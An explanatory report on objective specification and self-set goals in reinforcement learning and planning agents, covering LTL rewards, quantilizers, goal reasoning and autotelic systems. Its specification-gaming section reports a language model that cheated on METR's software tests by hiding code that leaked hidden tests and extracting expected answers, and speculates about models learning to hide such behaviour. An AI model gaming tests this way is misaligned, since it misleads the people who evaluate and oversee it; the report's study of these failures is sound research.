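Designers who find rewards hard to write can give a reinforcement learner a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) and have it maximise the probability that the formula comes true. They commonly combine the environment with an automaton built from the formula, attach rewards to the automaton's modes and run a standard learning algorithm. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove that no general method can translate every LTL formula into discounted rewards so that the best policy for the rewards is also the best for the formula, even if the rewards have a memory. The proof concerns translations made without knowing the probabilities of different outcomes, since the agent has yet to learn them.

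In the truck example, discounting can make the agent choose a shorter route over a safer one. Suppose again that the pond traps the truck once in a hundred crossings, and that arrival earns a reward of 1 with γ = 0.99. The direct route is worth 0.99 × 0.99⁴, or about 0.951, and the detour is worth 0.99⁶, or about 0.941. An agent maximising reward would therefore cross the pond, although only the detour is certain to succeed. Raising γ would correct this case, but the same error would recur if the risk of being trapped were small enough.

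Yang and colleagues show that the choice of reward is not the only source of the difficulty. For discounted rewards, some algorithms guarantee that a learner will be nearly optimal, with high probability, after a number of trials that it can calculate in advance. For LTL formulas, such algorithms exist only if a fixed number of steps always settles whether the formula is true. "Eventually at the factory" fails this test because a truck that has not arrived yet might still arrive later. "Never in the pond" also fails because a truck that has avoided the pond so far might enter it later.

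The proof uses two environments. In both, the agent waits in a state with two buttons. One button has a tiny probability of taking it to the goal, the other has the same probability of taking it to a trap, and otherwise nothing happens. The environments differ only in which button does which. If the probability is one in a million, there is about a 99% chance that after 10,000 presses the agent has seen nothing useful and has to guess. More presses would help, but for any number of presses there is a probability small enough that the agent will probably still have to guess. If it then keeps pressing the button it chose, it will eventually reach the goal or fall into the trap, depending on whether it guessed right.

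With discounted rewards, the same mistake hardly matters. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives with a one-in-a-million chance per press is worth about 0.000009 at the start, so an agent that guesses wrong is still nearly optimal. The learning guarantee therefore holds because discounting gives almost no weight to the distant future.

Alur and colleagues independently proved that no such guarantee is possible for goals that require eventually reaching something or always avoiding something. Neither result applies to a planner that already knows the probabilities. A deadline also restores the guarantee, because a goal such as "at the factory within twenty moves, without entering the pond" has either been met or failed after twenty moves.

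### Gaming the score

Even when a suitable score exists, the designer may write a different one. Specification gaming means satisfying an objective as written while defeating its purpose. Suppose the owner counts deliveries with a sensor at the factory gate and the truck has to drive back for each load. Over 24 moves, the truck can bring three loads through the pond, or it can bring one load and then repeatedly back out of the gate and drive in again, triggering the sensor eleven times.

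Real learners have done much the same. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, cites an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners that drove in a small circle to hit the same boost repeatedly and never completed the race. Simulated creatures that researchers evolved to walk quickly grew large legs and fell over, which briefly gave them a high speed.

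Tests of language models released in 2026 show that the problem has continued. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks before its limited release that June. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had over 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR uses them to estimate a model's time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

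METR defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of any public model METR had tested with the same kind of agent harness. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the time horizon depended heavily on how it treated such attempts:

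| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, and METR does not consider any of the three robust. Discarding the attempts in which METR detected cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting those attempts as failures puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, as Transformer notes, but that figure still counts any cheating METR missed as success. METR concluded, partly from other benchmark results that OpenAI supplied, that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

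*OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's documentation also acknowledges cheating. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. METR also believes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate does not depend only on the model. The cheating does not prove that the model calculates a score as it works, but developers do train such models partly by rewarding solutions that pass tests, and this training can reinforce any method of passing them.

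METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR would worry more if later models showed much less of this behaviour, because they might have learned to hide it.

### Scores inside the agent

A planning agent may also have to estimate its score. It might use a reward model, which is trained to predict how people would rate a result, or apply a fixed scoring rule to futures that a learned world model predicts. In both cases the agent chooses the plan with the best estimated score, and that plan may rank first partly because its score was overestimated.

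Suppose a planner compares equally good plans, and its estimate of each one contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point. If it compares ten plans, it will overestimate the one it chooses by about 1.5 points on average. With a thousand plans, it will overestimate by about 3.2 points. A more thorough search therefore raises the chosen plan's estimated score without improving the plan. Errors that make a plan look bad do less harm, because the planner usually discards that plan and has others to choose from.

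Real errors are rarely so random, and a planner can exploit a systematic one repeatedly. If the truck's world model wrongly predicts that the truck can drive through a fence, every plan that goes through it will look like a shortcut. Carey describes the same problem in physics simulators, which are also world models. Simulated swimmers and walkers gained energy from errors in how the programs handled collisions and approximated motion over time, so they performed well in the simulator by moving in ways a real body could not.

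The computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed an agent architecture in 2022 that depends on scores of this kind. The agent uses a learned world model to predict the results of possible actions, then picks the actions with the lowest predicted cost. One cost module is built in, and the agent cannot alter it. A second module learns to predict the first module's future output. Fixing the first module prevents the agent from rewriting its basic preferences, but during planning that module evaluates states predicted by the world model. If the world model wrongly predicts a safe state, the built-in module will assign it a low cost. The second module adds its own prediction errors. The design therefore needs a way to detect unreliable predictions or to limit how extensively the agent searches among predictions.

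### Stopping short of the maximum

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, an agent whose search is limited. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that it starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those people take in the same situation, weighted by how often they take them. The agent ranks these actions by its score and picks at random from the best fraction q, with each action's chance proportional to its frequency in the base distribution. With q = 1 it imitates the base behaviour, and as q approaches 0 its choice approaches the highest-scoring action in that distribution.

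Suppose the truck has records of 1,000 trips by human drivers. Five of them crossed the pond, and those five were the fastest. If the score is speed, different agents behave as follows:

| Agent | Trips it chooses from | Chance of crossing the pond |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator (q = 1) | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.1 | 100 | 5% |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.01 | 10 | 50% |
| Maximiser | 5 | 100% |

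The table illustrates a general bound. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Restricting the choice to the best fraction q can multiply the probability of an action by at most 1/q:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the harm that an action does, which may be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding over all actions gives:

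expected harm under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under D

With q = 0.1, the expected harm is at most ten times that of the base behaviour. The designer doesn't need to know what c measures, so the bound also covers harms that nobody thought to put in the score. Carey points out that a weighted sum of a score and an imitation bonus has no such bound, because the agent may choose an action that no human ever took.

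However, a limit of ten times the base harm is only reassuring if the base harm is small. A rare catastrophe in the base behaviour could become ten times as likely. MIRI also reports that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results, and when the agent makes repeated choices. If a truck applies q = 0.1 separately to three decisions, a particular harmful sequence can become up to 1,000 times as likely as in the base behaviour.

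Another objection is that, for any agent that aims only for a good-enough result, building a second agent that maximises the score is an effective way to get one. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will rarely do this if people rarely do it, so this protection also depends on the base distribution.

Carey shows that the guarantee also depends on how the score is wrong. The guarantee is useful when the score overestimates how well the agent is doing, for example because it leaves out harms. If the score can overestimate performance only by a limited amount but underestimate it by any amount, either pure imitation or full maximisation has a better guarantee. If the score can be wrong by any amount in either direction, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

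Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with deliberately faulty scores. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, although its real task was to move forward without falling. In all three tasks, quantilizers did better at the real task than agents that maximised the faulty score, which did poorly. In the detailed results, quantilizers clearly beat imitation only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01, although the paper's abstract says that quantilization outperformed the baselines. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. This may be partly because they learned from a limited number of recorded games and only approximated quantilization.

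## How does an agent come to set its own goals?

In the examples so far, a human wrote the objective and the agent worked out how to meet it. An agent can also set part of the objective. The table lists five ways this can happen, ordered by how much the agent decides. The ordering is this report's own, and many systems combine several of these ways.

| What the agent decides | What the truck might do |
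|---|---|
| Subgoals for an assigned goal | Told to reach the factory, it first aims for a cell next to it |
| Which of several given goals to pursue | Given a delivery and a refuelling stop, it refuels first |
| New goals, under a fixed drive | With a drive to visit new cells, it aims for the bottom left corner |
| Its own test of success | It writes a program that reports whether it has explored enough |
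| The drive itself | It replaces its preference for new cells with a preference for clean ones |

### Subgoals and choices among given goals

*Hierarchical Goal Networks and Goal-Driven Autonomy* (Shivashankar, Alford and colleagues, 2013) describes a planner that splits goals using "methods", which are rules for replacing one goal with a sequence of easier ones. People write the methods, and the planner decides which to apply. One method for finding routes is to reach a place by first reaching one of its neighbours. To reach the factory at t5, the truck would first aim for t4 or b5. Applying the method again to t4 gives t3 or b4, and so on back to the start.

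The method does not indicate which neighbour to prefer, and this choice made a large difference in tests on road networks linking three cities. With the method alone, the planner could handle only ten locations per city, and even then its routes were poor. When it also used a general-purpose estimate of how much work would remain after each option, it solved every problem, including those with 100 locations per city.

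Subgoals can also cause side effects. An agent assigned the goal "be at t5" could reach t4 through t3, the pond, which its owner never approved as a goal.

Shivashankar and colleagues argue that the planner should also choose which goal to pursue next, because it is often hard to compare two goals without planning for both. For example, when a delivery truck is low on fuel, the planner has to predict how much fuel the delivery will use before it can determine whether refuelling can wait.

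### Goal-driven autonomy

Goal reasoning also covers agents that add goals nobody gave them. Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning*, identifies two circumstances in which this is useful: when the human operator is out of reach for part of the time, and when nobody can list the right goal for every situation in advance. If designers could supply a complete list, the agent would only have to look up its goal.

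Several research groups have built on a model called goal-driven autonomy. In this model, the planner returns a plan together with the states it expects after each action. While the agent carries out the plan, it repeats four steps:

1. It compares what it observes with what it expected and notes any discrepancy.
2. It looks for an explanation of the discrepancy.
3. It formulates a new goal if the explanation calls for one.
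4. It manages the competing goals and decides which one the planner should work on next.

Aha's group at the US Naval Research Laboratory tested this cycle on a small unmanned underwater vehicle, a type that can be out of contact with its operators for weeks. The vehicle had three assigned goals: reach a starting point, survey an area of seabed and return. During the mission, the agent detected engine noise from a simulated surface vessel. It treated the noise as a discrepancy and explained it as a vessel in range. No rule attached a goal to that explanation, so the survey continued. In some trials the vessel also sent out sonar pings, and the agent concluded that a hostile vessel was searching for it. A rule then produced a high-priority goal to reach a safe point. The goal manager ranked this goal above the survey, and the planner worked out a route. When the pings stopped, the agent concluded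 that the hostile vessel had left and resumed the survey.

The agent responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials and in six trials in Chesapeake Bay, where the underwater vehicle was real but the surface vessel was simulated. However, the scenarios were simple, and the agent only had to work out when to retreat, because the researchers had already written the rule that hostile sonar calls for a retreat.

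The same group built a less scripted agent that controls aircraft in simulated air combat. Its goals are target levels for several weighted "desires", such as staying safe and disrupting enemy movements. It may change its goal when it expects the current one to fail or when it finds a better target. In 200 simulated battles between teams of four aircraft, it won 165 and lost 5 against an agent written by experts. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing goals, since the two agents differed in many other ways. The full system also did significantly better than versions with one component simplified, including a version with a simpler goal manager.

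Aha warns that goal reasoning is "inherently dangerous if not properly constrained", because an agent's new goals may conflict with what its operator intended. Most goal reasoning agents follow commands and consider other goals only when the operator is unavailable. Aha's group has also studied "rebel agents" that can object to or refuse a command, for example because they have information the operator lacks.

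### Changing an assigned goal

An agent can also replace a goal it cannot achieve with a similar one that it can. Researchers have built this ability into MIDCA, the Metacognitive Integrated Dual-Cycle Architecture. MIDCA reasons in two cycles, one about the world and the other about the agent's own reasoning (Amos-Binks and Dannenhauer, 2019, *Anticipatory Thinking*).

In one test, the agent had to build towers of mortared blocks but did not always have enough mortar. If a tower needs three mortared joints and the agent has one piece of mortar, the planner in the world-facing cycle finds no plan. The other cycle detects this failure in a record of the planner's activity and sets itself the goal of having an achievable goal. It then replaces "A is mortared to B" with the more general "A is on B", and the planner succeeds.

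MIDCA's developers did 260 runs, varying the amount of mortar and the number of goals. A tower earned one point for each block and another for each mortared joint. When there was enough mortar, the ability to change goals made no difference. When mortar was scarce, an agent with fixed goals could score nothing, while the agent that changed its goals still earned points for towers built without mortar.

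The size of this benefit depends on which planner the agent is compared with. The agent with fixed goals scored nothing because it never attempted a plain tower. A planner that maximised the points directly, treating each mortared joint as a soft goal, would have built a plain tower without changing any goal. Changing the goal can also be the wrong response. If the owner needs the mortar to keep the tower from falling, a plain tower may be worse than none. A planner that reports failure lets the owner decide whether to build one.

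### Is goal reasoning just planning?

Amos-Binks and Dannenhauer describe a rover that generates a goal of being fully charged when its battery falls to a certain level, then plans a route to the power source and plugs itself in. The example comes from work on an agent called MADbot, which showed that programmers can produce this behaviour in two ways. They can write a separate process that adds the charging goal, or make sufficient charge a precondition of every action. With the precondition, the planner has to include charging stops in its plans, and the agent never needs to generate its own goal.

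*Goal Reasoning as Multilevel Planning*, by Paredes and Ruml, extends this point to goal reasoning in general. Earlier experiments in a strategy game had found that an agent with a goal reasoner did better than agents that planned only once or kept replanning for their original goal. Paredes and Ruml suspected that a better planner would do just as well, so they built a simplified world with the same kinds of problem. A harvester collects food on a grid where food, obstacles and an enemy may be hidden. It gains 50 points for each delivery of food, and loses 1 for each move and 10 for sharing a cell with the enemy.

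Before each move, the planner generates one or more complete versions of the world that fit its current information, each with the hidden objects in specific places. It finds the best plan in each version and takes the action with the best average result across the versions. After the move, it updates its information and repeats the process.

In one run, the harvester was on its way to a known food source when it found a nearer one, and it took that food home instead. In another, it gave up on a food source after discovering that obstacles blocked every path. In ten further runs with a hidden enemy, the planner could send a defender along with the harvester before any enemy had appeared. The planner was maximising the same score throughout, though an observer might describe all of this as changing goals.

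These few runs show that a planner can produce such behaviour without a separate goal reasoner. Paredes and Ruml did not run a goal reasoner in the same world, so the runs don't show whether the planner does as well as one would. They doubt that a single planner could cope with something as large as an emergency response. For such problems they suggest several levels of planning, in which an action chosen at one level, such as "rescue survivors", becomes a goal for the level below.

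Cardona-Rivera, Gardone and colleagues argue in *Re-examining the Planning Basis of Goal-driven Autonomy Problems* that planning and goal reasoning study different problems. They accept that ordinary planners generate subgoals and choose among them, but in a planning problem the goal is fixed from the start, whereas in a goal-reasoning problem it can change along the way. Their example is an adventure game in which every action has a predictable result and the player can see everything relevant. A classical planner could find a way to complete any given quest, but it could not play the whole game because it has no means of adopting a new goal when a character asks the player to fetch something.

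They propose to describe such changes in the same form as STRIPS actions. A "refinement" r has preconditions, goals to add and goals to delete. If g is the current set of goals and s is the current state, the new set is:

β(g, r, s) = (g \ Del(r)) ∪ Add(r), if g and s together contain everything in Pre(r)

In the adventure game, the preconditions might be that the player and the character are in the same place, and the added goal would be that the character has the item.

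Cardona-Rivera and colleagues leave the algorithms to later work and report no experiments. Their definition makes clear that changing a goal is a different operation from achieving one, but it doesn't prove that an agent needs a separate component to do it. A planner that earned points for every completed quest could treat a character's request as a new way to earn points. The choice of design affects how people can check the agent. They can read an explicit list of goals and refinements, but if the agent has only a score, they have to work out which goals the score will lead it to pursue.

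### Agents that plan for their own rewards

*Toward Self-Motivated, Cognitive, Continually Planning Agents* (Liu and Schubert, 2015) describes an agent that never stops planning and treats goals only as a means to reward. The agent, called ME for "Motivated Explorer", lives in a simulated world of places connected by roads. It can eat, sleep, play the piano, take lessons and ask other characters questions. Each activity or situation has a positive or negative reward, and the agent tries to maximise the total over the long term.

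ME typically looks three to five actions ahead. It adds up the expected rewards and costs of each sequence, takes the first action of the best one and then plans again. It reconsiders its goal after every action, even without the kind of discrepancy that prompts an agent to do so in goal-driven autonomy. For example, it may stop to play the piano on its way to a meal if doing so increases the expected total.

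Liu and Schubert compared ME with a version that had one fixed goal: to eat pasta it had cooked itself. This took at least 14 actions, including cooking lessons, paid work and a trip to buy ingredients. Because the agent looks only a few actions ahead, a reward for the final meal would not have influenced its first actions, so they had to reward the steps leading to it as well. The agent usually reached its goal with few mistakes, but it ignored its growing hunger and fatigue and passed up other rewards. Its average total was 193, compared with 1,260.85 for the normal ME.

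The gap is partly due to the test, which scored both versions on all the rewards, although the fixed-goal version ignored most of them. If the owner only wanted pasta, the fixed-goal version would be the better agent. To get the same result from the normal ME, the owner would have to make cooking rewarding enough to compete with everything else it could do.

### The parts of an autotelic agent

ME pursues rewards directly, whereas an autotelic agent practises reaching goals of its own. In the notation of *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a goal g has two parts:

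g = (z, R)

Here z is the description and R is the measure of progress, called the achievement function. If the truck's goal is to be in the bottom left corner, z might be the coordinates of b1. R could return 1 when the truck is within a small distance of those coordinates and 0 otherwise. A description can also be an image of the desired result or a sentence such as "grow any blue object". For a sentence, R has to compute whether the current state matches the words.

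The agent needs three further parts to use such goals:

- A generator produces possible goals, such as every cell on the grid or every sentence of a certain form.
- A selector picks the next goal to practise. It may pick at random or follow a drive such as novelty or learning progress, which is the recent change in how well the agent performs on a goal.
- A goal-conditioned policy takes the current state and the description z and returns an action. A single policy can therefore serve many goals.

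The agent selects a goal, tries to reach it, uses R to reward itself and updates its policy. It can also learn from a failed attempt by replacing the original goal with the outcome it reached. If the truck aimed for b1 but ended up at b3, the agent can use the attempt as an example of how to reach b3. Some agents also revise the generator, the selector or the achievement function as they learn.

An agent is autotelic in the survey's sense if it selects its own goals, even if a programmer supplied the possible goals and their achievement functions. More advanced agents also learn how to describe goals, which goals are possible, or how to recognise success. Only a few systems learned all three when the survey appeared.

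The label can also depend on what counts as part of the agent. Agent57, a game-playing system, automatically adjusts the balance between rewards from the game and rewards for exploring. Its developers treated this mechanism as separate from the agent, but according to the survey, Agent57 is selecting its own goals if the mechanism is included.

A language model can also generate goals. The harness prompts the model with a description of the current situation and what the agent has already done, and the model suggests what to try next. It can propose goals that no programmer listed, drawing on its training text for activities that people find useful or interesting.

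A goal proposed by a language model, such as "make the garden nicer", is only a description, so the agent still needs an achievement function to determine whether it has met the goal. A programmer can write tests for the kinds of goal the model is likely to propose. Otherwise the model has to judge the result itself or write a program to check it, and the agent then decides both what to attempt and whether it has succeeded. It may also be hard to identify why the agent chooses one goal over another. If the prompt does not specify what makes a goal worth choosing, the choice depends on tendencies the model acquired in training.

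### Can an agent choose all of its own objectives?

The planning agents described above select goals by criteria that people supplied. The underwater vehicle has a rule about sonar, and the combat agent has weighted desires. In Liu and Schubert's framework, the user writes the functions that assign rewards. Amos-Binks and Dannenhauer note that designers of MADbot and similar systems know the functions that trigger new goals when they design the agent. Cardona-Rivera and colleagues suggest that all goal reasoners share a drive to restore conditions they are meant to maintain, and their definition includes those conditions in the problem.

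A more general argument suggests that this is unavoidable. An agent needs some criterion to select one goal over another. If it also selected that criterion, it needed another criterion to do so. An agent has existed for only a limited time, so it cannot have made an endless series of selections, and the first must have used a criterion that the agent did not select. Picking goals at random doesn't avoid this, because something else determined the options and their probabilities. Deliberately replacing its drive doesn't avoid it either, because the agent must judge the new drive by a standard it already has.

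If the argument is right, no agent defines its objectives entirely by itself, and the useful question is how much it decides. It also means that people cannot judge an agent's safety from its current goal alone. Suppose the owner of the truck with a drive for novelty reviews each destination before the truck leaves. The truck could propose up to eight harmless cells in turn, and the owner would have no reason to refuse any of them. The pond would then be the only new cell left, which the owner could have predicted on the first day by examining the drive.

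The argument is harder to apply when the drive comes from training. Developers choose a language model's training data and the behaviour they reward, but they don't write down every preference that results. The coding agents that Cloos, Norelli and colleagues left without a task still chose activities, and they could do so without anyone having written a rule to rank them. The agent didn't select the outcome of its training either, so that part of the argument still holds, but it doesn't follow that a human selected the agent's drive. Developers who reward a model for passing tests may get one that looks for ways to cheat, even though none of them wanted that.

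Training may not produce one unified drive. A model might prefer one activity under one prompt and another when the wording changes. The argument shows only that the agent's choices depend on something it did not choose, which could be a loose collection of tendencies. People do not choose the tastes and habits they start out with either, so the argument gives no reason to think that a machine's goals are less its own than a person's are.

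The main difference for safety is that people can read a drive that somebody wrote, but usually have to infer a trained one from the agent's behaviour. If the truck had learned its drive in training and happened to leave the pond until last, its first eight trips would fit a preference for new cells and a preference for clean water equally well. The owner would not find out which preference the truck had until the ninth trip.

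## Do self-set goals help an agent explore?

An assigned goal defines success but may not help the agent achieve it. Suppose a robot must cross a maze with 20 junctions. At each junction, one turn leads onwards and the other to a dead end, and the robot receives a reward only at the exit. If it turns at random, it will reach the exit about once in a million attempts (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). Every other attempt earns zero, so a reinforcement learner cannot tell that an attempt with 19 correct turns was better than one with none. Rewards this rare are called sparse. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure of standard reinforcement learning on very hard problems to sparse rewards.

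Now suppose the robot sets itself the goal of reaching a junction it has not seen before. It remembers each wrong turn and starts again from the entrance. It can run into at most 20 dead ends, so it reaches the exit by its 21st attempt, even though it never aimed for the exit.

This works because a new junction looks different from a dead end, so the robot can see that it is making progress. Self-set goals would not shorten the search for the right setting of a lock with 20 switches that stays shut until every switch is right, because nothing shows progress before the lock opens. They also would not help a planner that already had an accurate map of the maze, since it could search the map. They are useful to agents that still have to learn how their world works or how to act in it.

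### Surprise, novelty and learning progress

The robot's preference for unseen junctions is one kind of drive. Another is surprise. The agent predicts the next state ŝ′, observes the actual next state s′ and rewards itself for the difference:

prediction error = ‖s′ − ŝ′‖²

Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, describe methods of this kind as a prominent class in reinforcement learning. A drive for novelty instead counts how often the agent has been somewhere or tried something. If N(g) is the number of times it has attempted goal g, a typical formula is:

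novelty = 1/√N(g)

Learning progress compares the agent's success rate p over its latest attempts with its success rate over the attempts before those:

learning progress = |p_recent(g) − p_earlier(g)|

The formula ignores the sign of the change, so the agent also returns to goals it has begun to forget. The overview *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates knowledge-based drives, which concern what the agent knows about its world, from competence-based drives, which concern how well it reaches its goals. Prediction error is a knowledge-based drive, while learning progress in this form is competence-based.

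Different drives can favour different goals. In this invented case, the delivery truck has three goals to choose from: reaching the factory, which it can already do every time; keeping a broken traffic light green, which it cannot do because the light changes at random whatever the truck does; and reversing into a narrow loading bay, which it is getting better at.

| Goal | Prediction error | Attempts | Novelty | Successes, previous ten → last ten | Learning progress |
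|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the factory (mastered) | 0 | 25 | **0.20** | 10 → 10 | 0 |
| Keep the light green (impossible) | **0.25** | 400 | 0.05 | 0 → 0 | 0 |
| Reverse into the bay (learnable) | 0.10 | 100 | 0.10 | 2 → 5 | **0.30** |

If the truck chooses goals by surprise, it goes to the traffic light. If it chooses by novelty, it drives to the factory another 75 times, until it has tried that goal as often as the loading bay. It practises reversing only if it chooses by learning progress, and it moves on once its success rate stops changing.

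### The noisy TV

The traffic light is a small version of a failure that researchers call the "noisy TV" problem. An agent rewarded for surprise explores a maze and finds a television showing random static. It cannot predict the next frame, so every frame earns it a reward, and it stops exploring to watch the screen.

Prediction error comes from both the agent's ignorance and randomness in the world, and practice can reduce only the ignorance. If the light is green half the time and the agent codes green as 1 and red as 0, its best prediction is always 0.5. The squared error is then 0.25 at every change, however long the agent watches. Novelty has the same weakness if the agent counts states instead of goals. A screen of 100 black or white dots has more than 10³⁰ patterns, so nearly every frame is new.

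One remedy is to reward only uncertainty that comes from ignorance. Plan2Explore, a 2020 method that Chen and colleagues mention, does this by training several predictors on the same experience and sending the agent where their predictions differ. The predictions differ for a room the agent has hardly visited, but they converge on the same average once the predictors have trained on enough static. Plan2Explore also uses a world model, so the agent can plan a route to a place it expects to learn from instead of having to find it by chance first.

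Learning progress avoids static too, but estimates of it can be noisy. Suppose the truck's goal is to guess the colour of the light. It will be right half the time and never improve. Its accuracy will still differ by about 18 percentage points on average between two batches of ten guesses, which looks like learning. With batches of 100 guesses, the average difference falls to about 6 points, but the agent then notices real progress much later.

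### The earlier case against fixed objectives

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman generalised these ideas in the 2010s. They argued that the steps towards an ambitious goal often don't resemble the goal, so an agent that measures only how close it is will reject them. If a wall separates a robot from the exit and the way round first leads away from the exit, a robot that minimises its distance to the exit will stay at the wall. A robot that looks for places it hasn't been will eventually go round.

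Two systems from 2019 use this approach. Go-Explore keeps a record of promising states, returns to one of them and explores from there. After exploring, it trains a policy that can reliably repeat what it found. It is known for its results on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with rewards so rare that earlier agents had made little progress. POET generates new obstacle courses while training agents to cross them, and moves agents between courses. Some agents solve a hard course after practising on courses that nobody would have chosen as preparation for it.

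Stanley and Lehman's argument gives a reason to explore, but it doesn't show that exploration will find any particular thing. Most unvisited places in a large world are useless, and an agent can keep finding new ones indefinitely. Later work has therefore focused on which new goals are worth practising.

### Habitats: a population of objectives

*Autotelic LLM-based exploration for goal-conditioned RL* describes a system in which a language model writes goals as reward functions in code. A single agent practises these goals, choosing among them by learning progress. In preliminary experiments, more of the system's goals were learnable than those of an adapted version of OMNI-EPIC, an earlier system.

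Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, took a different approach at Google DeepMind. They evolve a whole population of objectives. Each member of the population consists of a reward function in Python and a policy that has trained on that reward and nothing else. The system then repeats this cycle:

1. It trains a new policy from scratch for every new reward function.
2. It tests every policy under every reward in the population.
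3. It discards some of the pairs according to a survival rule.
4. A language model called the Planner reads the scores, decides how many new rewards to create, picks up to three parents for each and writes an instruction.
5. A second language model, the Mutator, turns each instruction into code, which must run without errors before it joins the population.

A reward and its policy are kept only if the policy scores higher on that reward than every other policy does, and higher than a policy that acts at random. Suppose a card game has three rewards: one for cards in ascending order, one for cards in ascending order with equal steps between them, and one for even cards only. The invented scores below run from 0 for the worst policy under each reward to 1 for the best.

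| Policy trained for | Ascending | Equal steps | Even cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Equal steps | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Even cards | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The "equal steps" policy is better at ascending order than the policy trained for it, so the "ascending" pair is excluded. The other two pairs remain if they also beat random play.

The rule, which compares a trained policy with a random one, filters out some of the same goals that a measure of learning progress would. It removes rewards that are the same whatever the agent does and rewards for something impossible, because a trained policy has no advantage on either. A purely random reward could occasionally survive by luck, because each score comes from a limited number of trials.

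Bolouri and colleagues measure behavioural diversity as the average cosine distance between the rows of this table. Two policies are alike if they do well and badly under the same rewards. The distance here is 0 for rows with the same proportions and 1 for rows with nothing in common. In the example, the two ascending policies are 0.10 apart, and each is at least 0.86 from the policy for even cards.

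They ran the system in four simulated environments. Three are standard physics simulations: a cart that balances a pole, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged runner called Cheetah. They switched off the built-in rewards in these three. The fourth, the Card Sandbox, has no built-in aim. It consists of a deck of 32 cards, a hand that holds one card and three places on the table.

The comparison used two simpler versions of the same system. In Independent Generation, the language model writes each new reward without seeing any earlier ones as parents. In Direct Mutation, it modifies surviving rewards, but no Planner looks at the population as a whole. These are the averages for the final populations:

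| Method | Behavioural diversity | Average score of policies on their own rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Habitats | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| Direct Mutation | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| Independent Generation | 0.16 | 0.75 |

Habitats was 1.8 times as diverse as Direct Mutation and 2.5 times as diverse as Independent Generation, and it had the most diverse final population in all four environments. In Cheetah, it produced policies that galloped backwards, crawled or jumped on the spot. It had no clear lead in how well policies performed on their own rewards, and Direct Mutation scored higher on that measure when averaged over all generations, at 0.84 against 0.78.

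The diversity figures of 0.38 and 0.22 are on different scales because each method scores its policies under rewards it wrote itself, a limitation that Bolouri and colleagues point out. The Planner's prompt also includes the diversity figure and instructions to explore more when it is low, so only Habitats could guide its exploration by the measure used to compare the three methods.

A better test is whether the policies are useful for other tasks. Before the evolution began, Bolouri and colleagues fixed ten further tasks in the Card Sandbox. They then froze 15 surviving policies from each method and trained a new policy that could only choose which of the 15 to use at each point. They compared it with a policy that learned each task from scratch in 20,000 episodes. With 10,000 episodes of training, the new policy did better in 62% of the comparisons when it used the Habitats policies, 53%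 when it used those from Direct Mutation and 47% when it used those from Independent Generation.

The library has a considerable advantage over learning from scratch, since it needed half the training on each new task. Its advantage over Direct Mutation is less certain, because the gap between 62% and 53% amounts to two or three of the 30 comparisons (ten tasks with three random seeds each). All ten tasks also belong to the card game, so it is unclear whether the robot policies would transfer as well.

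The choice of language model made a large difference to diversity. With Gemini 4 Argon, diversity in the Card Sandbox rose to 0.80, 62% higher than with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 110% higher than with Gemini 3.8 Flash. However, the push to explore still came from people, whose prompts ask for simple, interesting and diverse objectives and give examples, such as arranging cards in patterns.

### Absolute Zero: a model that sets its own exercises

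Language models can also set tasks for themselves. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a single model both to propose programming exercises and to solve them. The only example people supplied was a trivial program that returns its input unchanged. Each exercise consists of a program, an input and an output. For example, the program might double a number and add 3, so the input 4 gives the output 11. The model is given two of the three parts and has to work out the third. When the program is missing, the model is given several input-output pairs and a short description.

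A code executor acts as the verifier. It runs each proposed program to obtain the correct output, and rejects programs that crash, use certain risky software packages or give different outputs when it runs them twice. It later checks the model's answers in the same way. As solver, the model earns 1 for a correct answer. As proposer, it earns a reward that depends on p̂, the share of several trial attempts that succeed:

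proposer's reward = 0 if p̂ is 0 or 1, and 1 − p̂ otherwise

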